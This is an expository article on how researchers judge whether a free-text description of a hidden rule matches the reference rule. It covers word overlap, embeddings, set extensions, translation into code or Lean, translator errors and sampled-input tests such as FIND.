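# Judging whether two descriptions of a rule mean the same thing

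## What it means for two rule descriptions to say the same thing

In many experiments, a person or an AI model works out a hidden rule from examples and states it in ordinary words. Someone must then decide whether the statement is correct. Suppose the hidden rule is that three numbers stand in increasing order, and a participant writes "each number is bigger than the last". This is plainly right, though the wording differs. Another participant writes "the numbers never go down". This is close, but 3, 3, 7 fits the description and breaks the hidden rule, so two markers could reasonably disagree about giving credit. The reference rule is the one the experimenter knows to be correct, and the candidate description is the participant's free-text statement. Candidate descriptions must be scored against the reference rule consistently over hundreds or thousands of answers.

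Psychologists face this problem when they ask people to describe a rule they have learned. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, online participants learned to sort pairs of shapes into two invented categories, then had to explain in writing the rule they had found, or the best one they could come up with. In *Search and insight processes in card sorting games*, two raters classified such written reports as one of two known rules or as "no rule", and disagreed in 13 of 234 cases. According to *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), researchers in an earlier experiment also asked people to describe their rules, but found the descriptions much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying, and did not analyse them.

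People who build rule-discovery tests for AI need the same kind of score. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, put language models into a text adventure where the player reads accounts of earlier quests and must infer, for example, which weapon defeats which guardian. The models get one mark for acting on the rule efficiently and another for stating it. Humans beat the strongest model by 13% on average on the first mark and by 30% on the second, so the measured human lead depends heavily on how the researchers grade the wording. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), the descriptions are whole theories of how people choose, and a language model rates how closely each matches the decision rule that generated the data.

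Other researchers want to know whether models can explain themselves. If a model says it refuses requests involving cultural discrimination, *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats that claim as meaningful only if it predicts what the model does with such requests. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own internal workings and took the reference answers from existing techniques for inspecting a network. In both cases, researchers use the score to decide whether to believe the explanation.

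### Why matching words fails

Counting the words two descriptions share is the easiest way to compare them, but it doesn't reliably show whether they mean the same thing. "Each number is larger than the one before" and "each number is smaller than the one before" describe opposite rules, yet they share seven of the nine different words they use between them, a ratio of 0.78. "The three numbers are in strictly increasing order" describes the same rule as the first description, but the two share only the word "the", one of fifteen, a ratio of 0.07. If the first description were the correct answer, a marker who relied on shared words would accept the opposite rule and reject the equivalent one.

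This pattern is common, because people usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two and restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the same ratio on sets of written instructions and found it was about 0.72 between an instruction and its reversal, and about 0.06 between an instruction and a faithful full rewrite. The sets were small and one person labelled them, so the exact figures will differ for other texts, but reversals will probably still score higher than full rewrites. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives a short example of both failures. Against the reference "The cat sat on a mat", word-matching measures typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" above "My cat sat on a rug".

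Embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers to measure how similar they are, were meant to fix this. They recognise synonyms but remain weak at detecting reversals of meaning. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), which changed the legal force but kept 93% of the wording. On seven embedding-based measures, the edits moved the score by only 2 to 4% of the gap between the scores for identical and unrelated sentences. Baral assumed that the edits change the law and did not have lawyers rate them, but the assumption is safe for swaps of "must" and "may".

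Frias found something similar in a working product, a filter meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning has changed. The filter missed all 56 altered instructions in the test, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". The better embedding models could tell reversals from paraphrases fairly well when Frias held the number of shared words constant. But that number varies in real answers, and no single cutoff worked well across them.

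### Domain, extension and equivalence

A sounder comparison looks at what the rules do. The number-triple task illustrates this well because its rules are short and anyone can check them. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. The students proposed more triples, learned whether each one conformed, and wrote down the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Only six got it right on their first announcement. Most of the others gave a more specific rule, typically numbers rising by two, because they had tried only triples that fitted their own guess, and all of those triples also conformed to the actual rule.

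Wason ran the game and also had to grade the answers. The printed records show five correct answers, each worded differently, from "ascending numbers" to a long sentence saying that the second number exceeds the first and the third exceeds the second. Wason also accepted one student's answer that the figures "must be in numerical order", although it leaves open whether 4, 4, 7 would pass.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, gave the task the set-based vocabulary that later work has largely kept. Three terms are enough here:

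- The domain is the set of all inputs to which the rules apply. For Wason's task it is the set of all number triples.
- The extension of a rule is the set of inputs in the domain that the rule accepts.
- Two rules are equivalent over a domain if they have the same extension over it.

For their purposes, Klayman and Ha adopt the convention that versions of a rule count as identical if they pick out exactly the same set. Some researchers require more, since two rules can pick out the same set through different ideas.

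Whether two descriptions are equivalent depends on the domain. Over all number triples, "strictly increasing" and "never decreasing" differ because only "never decreasing" accepts 3, 3, 7. If the domain includes only triples of three different numbers, the two are equivalent because there are no ties. Loose wording can change the domain unintentionally. A teaching page from Oxford University Press gives Wason's rule as "Each digit is larger than the one before it". On a strict reading, this would exclude 8, 10, 12 from the domain because digits stop at 9, yet several of Wason's students tested that triple.

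Some recent studies fix the domain explicitly. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Wason's task for language models and draws the numbers from −99 to 100, which makes 8 million possible triples. It gives each rule as both a short phrase and a line of code, and lists "ascending" and "non-decreasing" as separate rules. A grader who treats those two phrases as interchangeable will therefore give wrong marks.

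A finite domain also makes it possible to prove that a guess is exactly right. Klayman and Ha point out that every test agrees with such a guess, but no single test proves it. Proof requires checking every case, which a tester could never finish in Wason's original task because there are infinitely many numbers.

### The five relations between two rules

There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10 if repeats are allowed, few enough to check them all. Suppose the reference rule is "strictly increasing". Any three different numbers can be put in increasing order in exactly one way, so the rule's extension contains one triple for each way to choose three different numbers from ten, or 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples.

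A candidate description can relate to this reference rule in five ways, which Klayman and Ha set out as pairs of circles. The extensions may coincide. The candidate's extension may lie wholly inside the reference rule's, or wholly surround it. The two may overlap, each with members that the other lacks. Or they may have no member in common. In this domain one candidate of each kind gives these counts:

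| Relation to the reference rule | Candidate description | Triples it accepts | Accepted by both rules | Accepted by the candidate only | Accepted by the reference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | each number is larger than the one before | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower | even numbers rising by two | 3 | 3 | 0 | 117 |
| Broader | never decreasing | 220 | 120 | 100 | 0 |
| Overlapping | the last number is 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 | 84 |
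| Disjoint | strictly decreasing | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The narrower candidate accepts only (2, 4, 6), (4, 6, 8) and (6, 8, 10). The broader one accepts the 120 strictly increasing triples, the 10 triples in which all three numbers are the same, and 90 with exactly one tie, because there are 45 ways to choose two different numbers and either can appear twice. "The last number is 10" accepts 10 × 10 = 100 triples, because the first two numbers are free. Of these, 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 are strictly increasing, because their first two numbers must be different, below 10 and in increasing order. Reversing every strictly increasing triple produces every strictly decreasing one, so there are also 120 of those, and no triple is both.

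Four of the five candidates are wrong, in different ways. "Even numbers rising by two" never accepts a triple that it should reject, but it leaves out 117 that it should accept. A marker who tested it only on triples that fit it, as Wason's students did, would find no error. "Never decreasing" leaves nothing out but accepts some triples that it should reject. How much credit each deserves depends on how the scorer weighs the two kinds of error.

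The size of the domain also affects how easy a fault is to notice. "Never decreasing" and "strictly increasing" give different answers on 100 of the 1,000 triples here, or one in ten. Over the 8 million triples that Jhaveri and colleagues use, they differ on 40,000, or one in two hundred. The rules are not equivalent in either domain, but a handful of test triples is much less likely to reveal the difference in the larger one.

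Guesses are usually narrower than the true rule, at least in games like Wason's. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced numbers with categories, so that a model might see three vertebrates and have to work out that the rule is "animal". A language model labelled how each working guess related to the true rule. For nearly all of the 12 models tested, the guess was narrower than the rule in more than half of the turns, and overlapping guesses were more common in failed games than in successful ones. These labels depend on the labelling model's judgement, because nobody can list every animal as one can list every triple.

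Judging the relation by eye is harder than the table makes it look, even for short arithmetic rules. One of Wason's students announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two and learned that this was wrong. The student later announced the same rule in different words, that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third, and seems to have taken the rewording for a new idea. Another student moved from "the middle number is the arithmetic mean of the other two" to a rule that the difference between neighbouring numbers is the same. Wason observed that these "do not mean exactly the same thing", because 5, 7, 5 fits only the later version, but he could not tell whether the student had noticed any difference. The mean rule accepts 50 of the 1,000 triples, since the outer numbers must be both odd or both even. The difference rule accepts 140, those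 50 plus another 90 in which the third number equals the first.

### Who decides, and how

Because raters disagree about such cases, studies report how well they agree, usually as Cohen's kappa for two raters or Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles larger groups, missing ratings and ordered scales. Both correct for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters each call 90 of 100 descriptions equivalent, chance alone would produce 82 matching verdicts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 90 of the 100, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

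Correcting for chance agreement matters in real data. When Bertolazzi and colleagues compared their models' verdicts with a human annotator's, raw accuracy was mostly between 85 and 95%, while kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.98. Agreement among human raters can also be low. Five law students rated, on a ten-point scale, whether simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. Baral recomputed their agreement and obtained an alpha of 0.325.

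Researchers have four main ways of deciding whether a candidate description matches the reference rule. They can turn both into programs and compare their outputs on inputs from the domain. They can have a person or a model apply the candidate description to a sample of inputs, then compare the results with those of the reference rule. They can ask people whether the description captures the intended idea. Or they can ask a language model, called a model grader, whether the two texts mean the same thing.

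## Translating both descriptions into programs and running them

A program gives a definite answer for every input it can handle. If the reference rule and the candidate description are both programs, a marker can run them on the same inputs and look for a case where they disagree. How elegantly the description was worded doesn't affect the result, and anyone who has the two programs can repeat the comparison. If one program accepts 3, 3, 7 and the other rejects it, the participant and the marker can both see where the rules differ, which gives them much more to discuss than a bare verdict of "not equivalent".

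The reference rule is often code already, because the experimenter needs code to run the game. The candidate description is a sentence, so a person or a model has to translate it into a program. Most doubts about the method concern this step, which is called executable translation.

### How the Eleusis benchmark compares rules

Eleusis is a card game from the 1950s in which one player invents a secret rule about which cards may be played, and the others try to work it out by playing cards. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) turns it into a test for language models, using 26 secret rules written in Python. Some rules concern single cards, such as "only red cards". Others depend on the cards accepted so far, such as "alternate between red and black". On each turn the model plays a card, learns whether the rule accepts it, and writes down its best guess at the rule with a confidence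 from 0 to 10. It can also formally announce its guess. A correct announcement earns more points if it comes early, and each wrong one loses two points.

To decide whether a guess is correct, Louapre uses this procedure:

1. A second language model translates the guess into Python.
2. A simulated game starts from the current state of the real one, with the same cards on the table.
3. At every turn, both programs decide whether they would accept each of the 52 possible cards.
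4. The game continues at random for up to 40 turns, and the computer runs 100 such continuations.
5. The guess counts as equivalent only if the two programs agree on every decision.

One comparison can therefore involve 100 × 40 × 52 = 208,000 decisions, and the guess fails if even one differs. The continuations are a sample, so the procedure can miss a difference that appears only after a rare run of cards. They also start mid-game, so the procedure accepts a guess that matches the secret rule only from that point on.

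Louapre considered two simpler methods. Comparing the text of the two rules fails because "alternating colors" and "red follows black, black follows red" describe the same constraint. Asking a language model whether the rules are equivalent risks bias or errors on edge cases. Human marking would have been slow because Louapre tests every guess with a confidence of 5 or higher, including those a model never announces, and the 12 models produced about 11,500 such guesses.

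### Proving equivalence instead of testing it

For some kinds of rule, a marker can replace the random sample with a complete check. In *Eleusis*, Kurzen treats a rule as a function that takes the line of accepted cards and a new card and returns yes or no. Kurzen sorts rules by "lookback", the number of earlier cards that matter. A rule like "only red cards" has a lookback of zero, so a marker can test whether another lookback-zero rule is equivalent to it by checking all 52 cards. If the previous card matters too, there are 52 × 52 = 2,704 combinations to check.

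Of Louapre's 26 rules, thirteen depend only on the new card and eleven also on the card before it. The other two, in which suits or ranks come in pairs, depend on the previous card and on whether the position in the line is odd or even. A complete comparison with any candidate that uses only this information needs 52 checks for the opening card and 2 × 52 × 52 for the later ones, or 5,460 in all. That is far fewer than the 208,000 decisions in the simulation, and the result doesn't depend on chance. The marker would still have to decide whether to count situations that cannot arise, such as a black card on the table when the rule allows only red ones.

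A candidate rule may depend on more of the earlier cards than the reference does. For example, some models guessed rules that count how often each rank has appeared. Checking every possible line is infeasible, since there are about 3 × 10^51 lines of 30 cards. The marker could require the translator to write programs that take only the new card, the previous card and the position as input, but some descriptions could not be translated that way.

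Two regular expressions can be proved equivalent or different even when the number of inputs is infinite. A regular expression is a pattern that accepts some strings of characters and rejects others. Any regular expression can be turned into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. Merging the states that behave alike gives the smallest possible automaton. Two expressions are equivalent exactly when their smallest automata are the same.

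Rules about the colours in a line of red and black cards give a small example. For "colours must alternate", the smallest automaton has four states: no cards yet, last card red, last card black, and rule broken. "No two neighbouring cards may share a colour" gives the same automaton, so the two descriptions are equivalent for lines of any length. "Red, black, red, black, and so on" needs only three states, because a red card must come next both at the start and after a black card, so those two states merge. This description is therefore not equivalent to the others, and the shortest line that shows the difference is a single black card, which only this description forbids.

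Kushman and Barzilay (2013), in *Using Semantic Unification to Generate Regular Expressions from Natural Language*, used this comparison of automata to score a system that translates requests such as "three letter word starting with 'X'" into regular expressions. Earlier researchers had often run such translations on an example and compared the outputs, which shows agreement only for that example. An automaton can be exponentially larger than its regular expression, but fewer than 0.25% of the expressions timed out with a limit of one second. Comparing automata became a common way to score the task, and *InfeRE* (2023) still uses it.

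*SemMT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared two English sentences in the same way to find errors in machine translation. It translated a sentence into Chinese and back, then turned the original and the result into regular expressions. In one case, "3 or more uppercase letters" came back as "no more than 3". The two patterns share only the strings of exactly three letters, so the comparison exposes the error.

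### Why no procedure works for every program

Python programs can do far more than finite automata, and no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of Python programs. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop or run for ever.

No procedure can always tell whether two rules are equivalent, even when both are easy to apply. For any program P, a card rule can accept every red card, and accept black cards too if P stops within as many steps as there are cards on the table. The dealer can apply this rule by running P for that many steps. If P never stops, the rule is equivalent to "only red cards". If P stops after a million steps, the two rules differ once there are a million cards on the table. Telling whether they are equivalent therefore requires telling whether P ever stops, and Turing proved that no procedure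 can do this for every program.

Kurzen describes an even worse rule, which can leave the dealer unable to tell whether a line of cards is legal. The dealer reads the line as pairs, each made of a red run and a black run. The line is legal if some sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, gives the same list of values in red as in black. Suppose the pairs are 3, 9 in red with 9 in black, 3, 10 in red with 10, 3 in black, and 3 in red with 3, 3 in black. Taken in reverse order, both colours give 3, 3, 10, 3, 9, so the line is legal. When no such sequence exists, a search might never end, and no program can decide for every line whether one exists.

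These results matter little for ordinary rule-discovery games, where the rules are short enough to state in a sentence. But they mean that a marker who allows arbitrary code will sometimes have to rely on testing or look for a proof for the particular case.

Mathematicians often have to look for proofs, because most theorems cover infinitely many cases. When they translate a theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, they need to know whether the translation states the right theorem. *ProofBridge* (2025) says that measuring how well a Lean statement matches a text is an unsolved challenge. It instead compares the Lean statement with a trusted Lean version of the same theorem and tries to prove that each implies the other.

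*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a proof can exist even when two statements mean different things. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are both provable, so each trivially implies the other, though they are unrelated. Card rules largely avoid this problem because they give different answers for different cards, whereas a theorem is always true. To exclude such cases, Li and colleagues accept a proof only if it turns one statement into the other by permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with equations from Lean's mathematical library.

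On 1,303 pairs of statements, the automatic search accepted no non-equivalent pairs, but it found only 65.6% of the equivalent ones. When a language model wrote the proofs and a program audited them, they identified 81.1% of a slightly larger set of equivalent pairs, again with no false acceptances. A failed search therefore does not show that two statements differ. A proof of equivalence also cannot reveal an error in the reference, because a candidate that copies the error will pass.

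### The translator is also a judge

The main objection to this method is that the translator decides what each description means before the programs run. If the translator misreads a description, the comparison gives an exact answer about the wrong rule. Three examples from the card game show how this can happen.

The translator can misread the sentence. Suppose the secret rule is that every red card must be a jack, queen or king, while any black card is allowed. A player writes "only face cards can be red", which is correct. The translator reverses the condition and writes a program that requires every face card to be red. The correct program accepts 32 cards, the 26 black ones and the six red face cards. The mistaken program accepts 46. The two disagree on half the deck, so the player loses points for a correct answer. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes reversed conditions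 in a checklist of errors to look for when translating sentences into logic, along with misplaced negations, confusion of "and" with "or", and wrong numbers.

The translator can also correct a mistake in the player's description. One of Louapre's rules allows only prime ranks, and the ace counts as 1, which is not a prime number. Suppose a player writes "only prime ranks: 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13". The player's rule accepts 28 cards, including the four aces, while the secret rule accepts 24. If the translator turns the word "prime" into a standard test for prime numbers, the program will leave out the aces. It will then match the secret rule, and the player will get credit for a rule that would fail in the game.

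Finally, the translator can invent a detail that the player left out. Another of Louapre's rules requires the rank to rise or stay equal after a red card, and to fall or stay equal after a black one. A player who writes "go up after red, down after black" has not mentioned equal ranks. After a red 7, a program that allows them accepts 28 cards and one that forbids them accepts 24. Whether the player passes depends on which reading the translator chooses. Real guesses can leave out much more. When the secret rule was that ranks come in pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed a long rule about suits and positions, and added the possibility that "the pattern breaks at position 8 with new rules". To write a program for that guess, the translator would have to decide what the new rules are.

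These errors affect scores differently. A random misreading usually makes a correct description fail, because very few programs match the reference on every decision. A wrong description passes only if the error turns it into the reference rule. Repairs are likely to do this, since experimenters and translators both tend to favour tidy, familiar rules. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists a bias towards common cases and a tendency to leave out parts of a sentence among the known faults of language models as translators.

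Louapre reports no error rate for the translator, but the results give some indirect evidence of its accuracy. All 12 models found six of the 26 rules in all three of their attempts. In each of those rounds, the translator must have handled at least one correct description properly, unless it accepted a wrong one. For the rule about paired ranks, the models succeeded in only three of 36 rounds (8%). The figures don't distinguish rounds in which the model failed to find this rule from rounds in which the translator misunderstood its description.

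Translation errors are unlikely to overturn Louapre's finding that models are overconfident. When models reported 80% confidence, their guesses were often correct only about 20% of the time. Translation errors could explain the whole gap only if they caused three out of every four correct guesses to be marked wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the results on the easy rules.

### How often translators make mistakes

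Most recent measurements come from mathematics, where the sentences are harder than card rules but usually more carefully worded. The most relevant comes from *LeanSide* (2026), which compares correct and incorrect steps in students' proofs. Its system translates each step into Lean to check it. Experts judged that the system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (just under 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (almost 19%). One main cause was that the system often fixed mistakes that stopped the Lean code from compiling, even though it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning. The other was that it tended to turn vague wording into a stronger claim than the student had intended.

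If the same rates held for card rules, a translator given 500 correct and 500 incorrect descriptions would mistranslate about 9 of the correct ones and 94 of the incorrect ones. Only some of those 94 mistranslations would match the reference rule, but a translator that looks almost perfect on correct descriptions could still give a noticeable number of players credit for incorrect ones.

Error rates also depend heavily on the model. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of them, and human reviewers confirmed translation errors in 54 of the 227 (23.8%). The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better with a single attempt and no tools. Two language models reviewed the translations that a model grader had rejected,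 and found one real error by Astra and three by Opus. The true counts may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the grader had accepted. Opus also helped review its own work, and the textbooks may have been in both models' training data.

Some of the errors come from conventions of the target language. One textbook statement is that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions but does not contain the identity. Similarly, if a card program ranks the ace as 1 but the player thinks of it as the highest card, a literal translation of "higher than the last card" will be wrong.

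Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of letting a model see error messages and revise its code until it runs. For GPT-5.2 with no other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that their graders accepted as faithful rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and were unfaithful also rose, from 9 to 76. Across the versions of the agent that could see error messages, 82.9% of translations were faithful after one or two steps, but only 11.5% after 19 to 24. If a benchmark lets its translator revise code until it works, it should at least record how many attempts each description took.

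The same study also supports formal comparison. GPT-5.2, acting as a grader, gave different marks to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent. Once two statements are in formal language, a proof can settle whether they are equivalent, even where the grader is inconsistent.

### Checking the translator

A simple safeguard is to translate each description several times and compare the resulting programs. If they all agree, the marker can use the result, and if they differ, a person can look at the description. If each translation had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, at least two out of three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But translators often make the same mistakes. When every model wrongly leaves the aces out of "prime ranks", the translations will all agree, however many there are. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors by different language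 models are correlated, so using models from several companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

The marker should also hide the secret rule from the translator. A translator that knows the rule allows equal ranks can easily read "go up" as including them. Hiding the rule removes this source of bias, but the translator can still guess what a typical rule would look like, and it can make the mistake about prime ranks without knowing the rule.

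Another check is to give the translator the reference rule's English sentence and see whether the resulting code matches the reference code. For Eleusis, this would mean translating 26 sentences and comparing the results with 26 Python functions. A mismatch would mean either that the translator is unreliable on that rule or that the sentence and the code never matched. Louapre reports no such test, though it would take little work.

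Passing that test would not be enough, because experimenters write more carefully than players do. Locascio, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Generation of Regular Expressions from Natural Language with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, generated 10,000 regular expressions with stiff but accurate descriptions, then paid people to reword them naturally. Their system recovered an equivalent expression for 88.7% of the stiff descriptions in the test set but only 58.2% of the reworded ones. This gap is a good reason to test a translator on sentences like the ones it will have to score, even though the system is long out of date and some people may have changed the meaning while rewording. The *LeanSide* results suggest that the test should also include wrong sentences, each paired with a program an expert wrote to match its literal meaning.

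Some methods can also check a translation when no correct version exists. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) does this for rules in statutes by translating back and forth between English and logic and testing whether the formal versions are equivalent. This can expose a lost condition, but it can miss a misreading that recurs in each translation. The method also repairs the errors it finds. Repair worked less well when a GPT model located the errors than when a Claude model did, so the check depends on the model used.

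Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, derive statements that should or should not follow from the original sentence, then check whether they follow from the translation. This method caught 89.6% of deliberately altered translations, compared with 63.3% for a model grader, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. Natural errors may be harder to catch. In the card game, a marker could ask whether the player's sentence allows an ace and then run the program on one, which would reveal that the translation had repaired the rule to "prime ranks".

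Clearer sentences help too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a mathematical problem that used "..." to stand for a limit. Two translation models failed on it, but one succeeded after the researchers spelled out the definition. A rule-discovery game could ask players what happens with ties or with the first card before anyone translates their answer. That would change the task slightly, because the question might make a player notice a gap in the rule.

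This method assumes that the rule can be written as a program. Cao and colleagues examined about 3.8 million sentences from news, parliamentary debates and the web, and found that 17% contained a quantity or a logical relation of the kind they wanted to translate. They could express about nine-tenths of those exactly, but phrases like "a few" had no exact equivalent. Rules about cards, numbers and strings can usually be programmed, but the category games of Bertolazzi and colleagues have rules like "animal". No short program can recognise an animal from its name, so a person or a model has to read the description and apply it to each case.

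## Applying the description to sampled inputs

Another way to score a candidate description is to give it to a reader who knows nothing else about the rule and check how often they correctly judge whether the rule accepts a new input. For example, a reader told that "the rule accepts only animals" can tell that it accepts a trout. The more answers the reader gets right, the more accurate the description is taken to be. The method doesn't require writing code, so it also works for rules about meaning or tone, such as one that accepts only sarcastic replies.

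The procedure has three steps:

1. The marker draws inputs from the domain that the player has not already seen.
2. A person or a language model reads the candidate description and decides, for each input, whether the rule accepts it.
3. The marker compares these labels with the reference labels and works out the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two match.

The reference labels can come from code or from experts. If the description is a model's account of its own behaviour, the labels come from what the model does.

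A translator chooses one reading of the description and applies it to every input, so one misreading can invalidate the whole score. A reader who judges each input separately can get one wrong without affecting the rest, but may apply the description inconsistently. Given "go up after red", the same reader might allow an equal rank in one round and forbid it in the next.

### How many inputs are needed

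Suppose two rules give different answers on a share *e* of the domain. They agree on a single random input with probability 1 − *e*, and on all of *n* independent random inputs with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.001 and *n* is 100, this is 0.999^100, or about 90%. So a description that is wrong on one input in a thousand will usually get a perfect score on a test of 100 inputs.

For a 95% chance of catching at least one difference, (1 − *e*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05. When *e* is small, this takes about 3/*e* inputs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *e* is about −*e*. If the descriptions differ on one input in a thousand, the marker needs about 3,000 inputs. If a description makes no errors on *n* random inputs, the marker can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than about 3/*n* of the domain. A perfect score on 100 inputs only rules out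 error rates above about 3% at that confidence.

These figures assume that the reader applies the description perfectly. A reader who slips on 3% of inputs will make about 30 mistakes in 1,000, give or take 5. If the description is also wrong on 0.5% of the domain, that adds only about 5 disagreements, which the marker could not distinguish from chance variation in the reader's mistakes. A person can help by checking whether the reader or the description caused each disagreement.

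### Which inputs to choose

The choice of inputs often matters more than their number. For example, if the reference rule is "strictly increasing" and the inputs are the 8 million triples that Jhaveri and colleagues use, the candidate "never decreasing" is too broad and is wrong on 40,000 triples. The candidate "each number is two more than the last" is far too narrow, since it accepts only 196 of the 1,313,400 triples it should. The table gives the chance that each wrong candidate gets a perfect score on 100 triples, if the reader makes no mistakes.

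| How the marker chooses the 100 triples | "Never decreasing" gets a perfect score | "Two more than the last" gets a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole domain | 61% | under 0.001% |
| Half accepted by the reference rule, half rejected by it | 74% | under 0.001% |
| Half accepted by the candidate, half rejected by it | 22% | 0.01% |
| Only triples that the candidate accepts | 5% | 100% |
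| Only triples with at least one tie | under 0.001% | 100% |

If every sampled triple satisfies the narrow candidate, no number of triples will show that it differs from the reference rule, which also accepts them all.

Balanced sampling takes half the inputs from those the reference rule accepts and half from those it rejects. Researchers often use it for rules that accept few inputs. If a rule accepts one input in a thousand, the description "it accepts nothing" agrees with it on 99.9% of random inputs but only 50% of a balanced sample. For "never decreasing", though, balancing makes the test slightly worse, because all the errors are on triples that the reference rule rejects, which now make up only half the sample.

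Boundary sampling concentrates on inputs close to the line between accepted and rejected, such as triples with ties. A third of those inputs expose "never decreasing", so a sample of ten includes at least one that does 98% of the time. None expose the narrow candidate, which correctly rejects every tie. A marker who doesn't know in advance how a description might be wrong should therefore mix several kinds of input.

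In adversarial sampling, someone reads both rules and looks for inputs on which they differ. A single confirmed case, such as 3, 3, 7, proves that the rules are not equivalent. But the agreement rate on such inputs does not show how often the description would fail in ordinary use. A marker who also wants to estimate that failure rate needs a random sample too.

For rules about meaning, there is also no complete list of inputs to sample from, so someone has to write or collect them. An easy collection can make a poor description look perfect. For example, if the rule accepts sarcastic replies and the test contains only sarcastic replies and weather reports, the description "it accepts anything that expresses an opinion" will match the rule on every input.

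### FIND and its three-way test

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built an early large test of this kind, with more than 2,000 hidden functions. A language model could try inputs, see the outputs and then describe what the function did. There were four types:

- 1,000 numeric functions, such as a straight line or a sine wave. Some combined two functions, some had random noise, and some returned random values over part of their range.
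- 1,000 functions on strings of letters, such as reversing a word or replacing one letter with another. Of these, 70% combined several operations.
- 200 concept functions, which scored how closely a word related to a concept such as road transport, or to either of two concepts.
- 75 factual relations, such as the one from a country to its capital. Two-thirds of them returned "undefined" for part of their domain, such as countries in South America.

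For the concepts and relations, the language model Vicuna-13B served as the function. It applied the relations correctly 91.2% of the time on average, so the reference outputs contained some errors.

Models described the numeric and string functions in both words and code, and Schwettmann and colleagues ran the code. They tested the code for string functions on only ten inputs, so code that fails on one string in ten would still get all ten right 35% of the time.

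The score for a description in words depended on whether an evaluator could use it to pick the real function's inputs and outputs from three samples. The other two samples came from other functions of the same type. For "maps countries to their capitals", the choices might be Germany and Berlin, Germany and Europe, or ruby and red. Each function had ten such questions, and an evaluator who guessed would get about a third of them right.

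Schwettmann and colleagues also checked the evaluators by giving them the correct descriptions, for which a perfect evaluator would score 100%:

| Evaluator | Strings | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 34.5% | 39.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.0% | 95.5% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4 | 90.0% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Vicuna-13B, trained for the task | 95.6% | 98.1% | 99.8% |

With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, a perfect set of string descriptions would have scored only 68%. The trained Vicuna did best, but its training questions covered the same functions as the test, so it might do less well on new functions. On a smaller sample, people scored 97.5% for concepts and 96.8% for relations. The trained Vicuna's scores for GPT-4's descriptions had rank correlations of about 0.9 with the scores people gave.

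However, the test is lenient. GPT-4 scored 82% for its descriptions of string functions but only 23% for its code, partly because code has to be correct in every detail, while a description only has to fit the real sample better than it fits two samples from other functions. The leniency is clearer for relations with an "undefined" region. The models almost never discovered the region, yet their descriptions scored slightly higher than those for the unaltered relations. Only two of the ten questions came from that region, and even there, "Peru, undefined" might look like the best match for "maps countries to their capitals" if the alternatives are about gemstones and rivers.

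Schwettmann and colleagues suggest adding more questions from the altered region. They still found their test more sensitive than asking GPT-4 to compare two descriptions directly, because GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same concept.

### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers use a similar test on the reasons AI models give for their answers. Nobody knows the model's real rule in these cases, so researchers use its answers to new questions as the reference.

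*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation passes if the model says so, even though the answer is false. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it said no.

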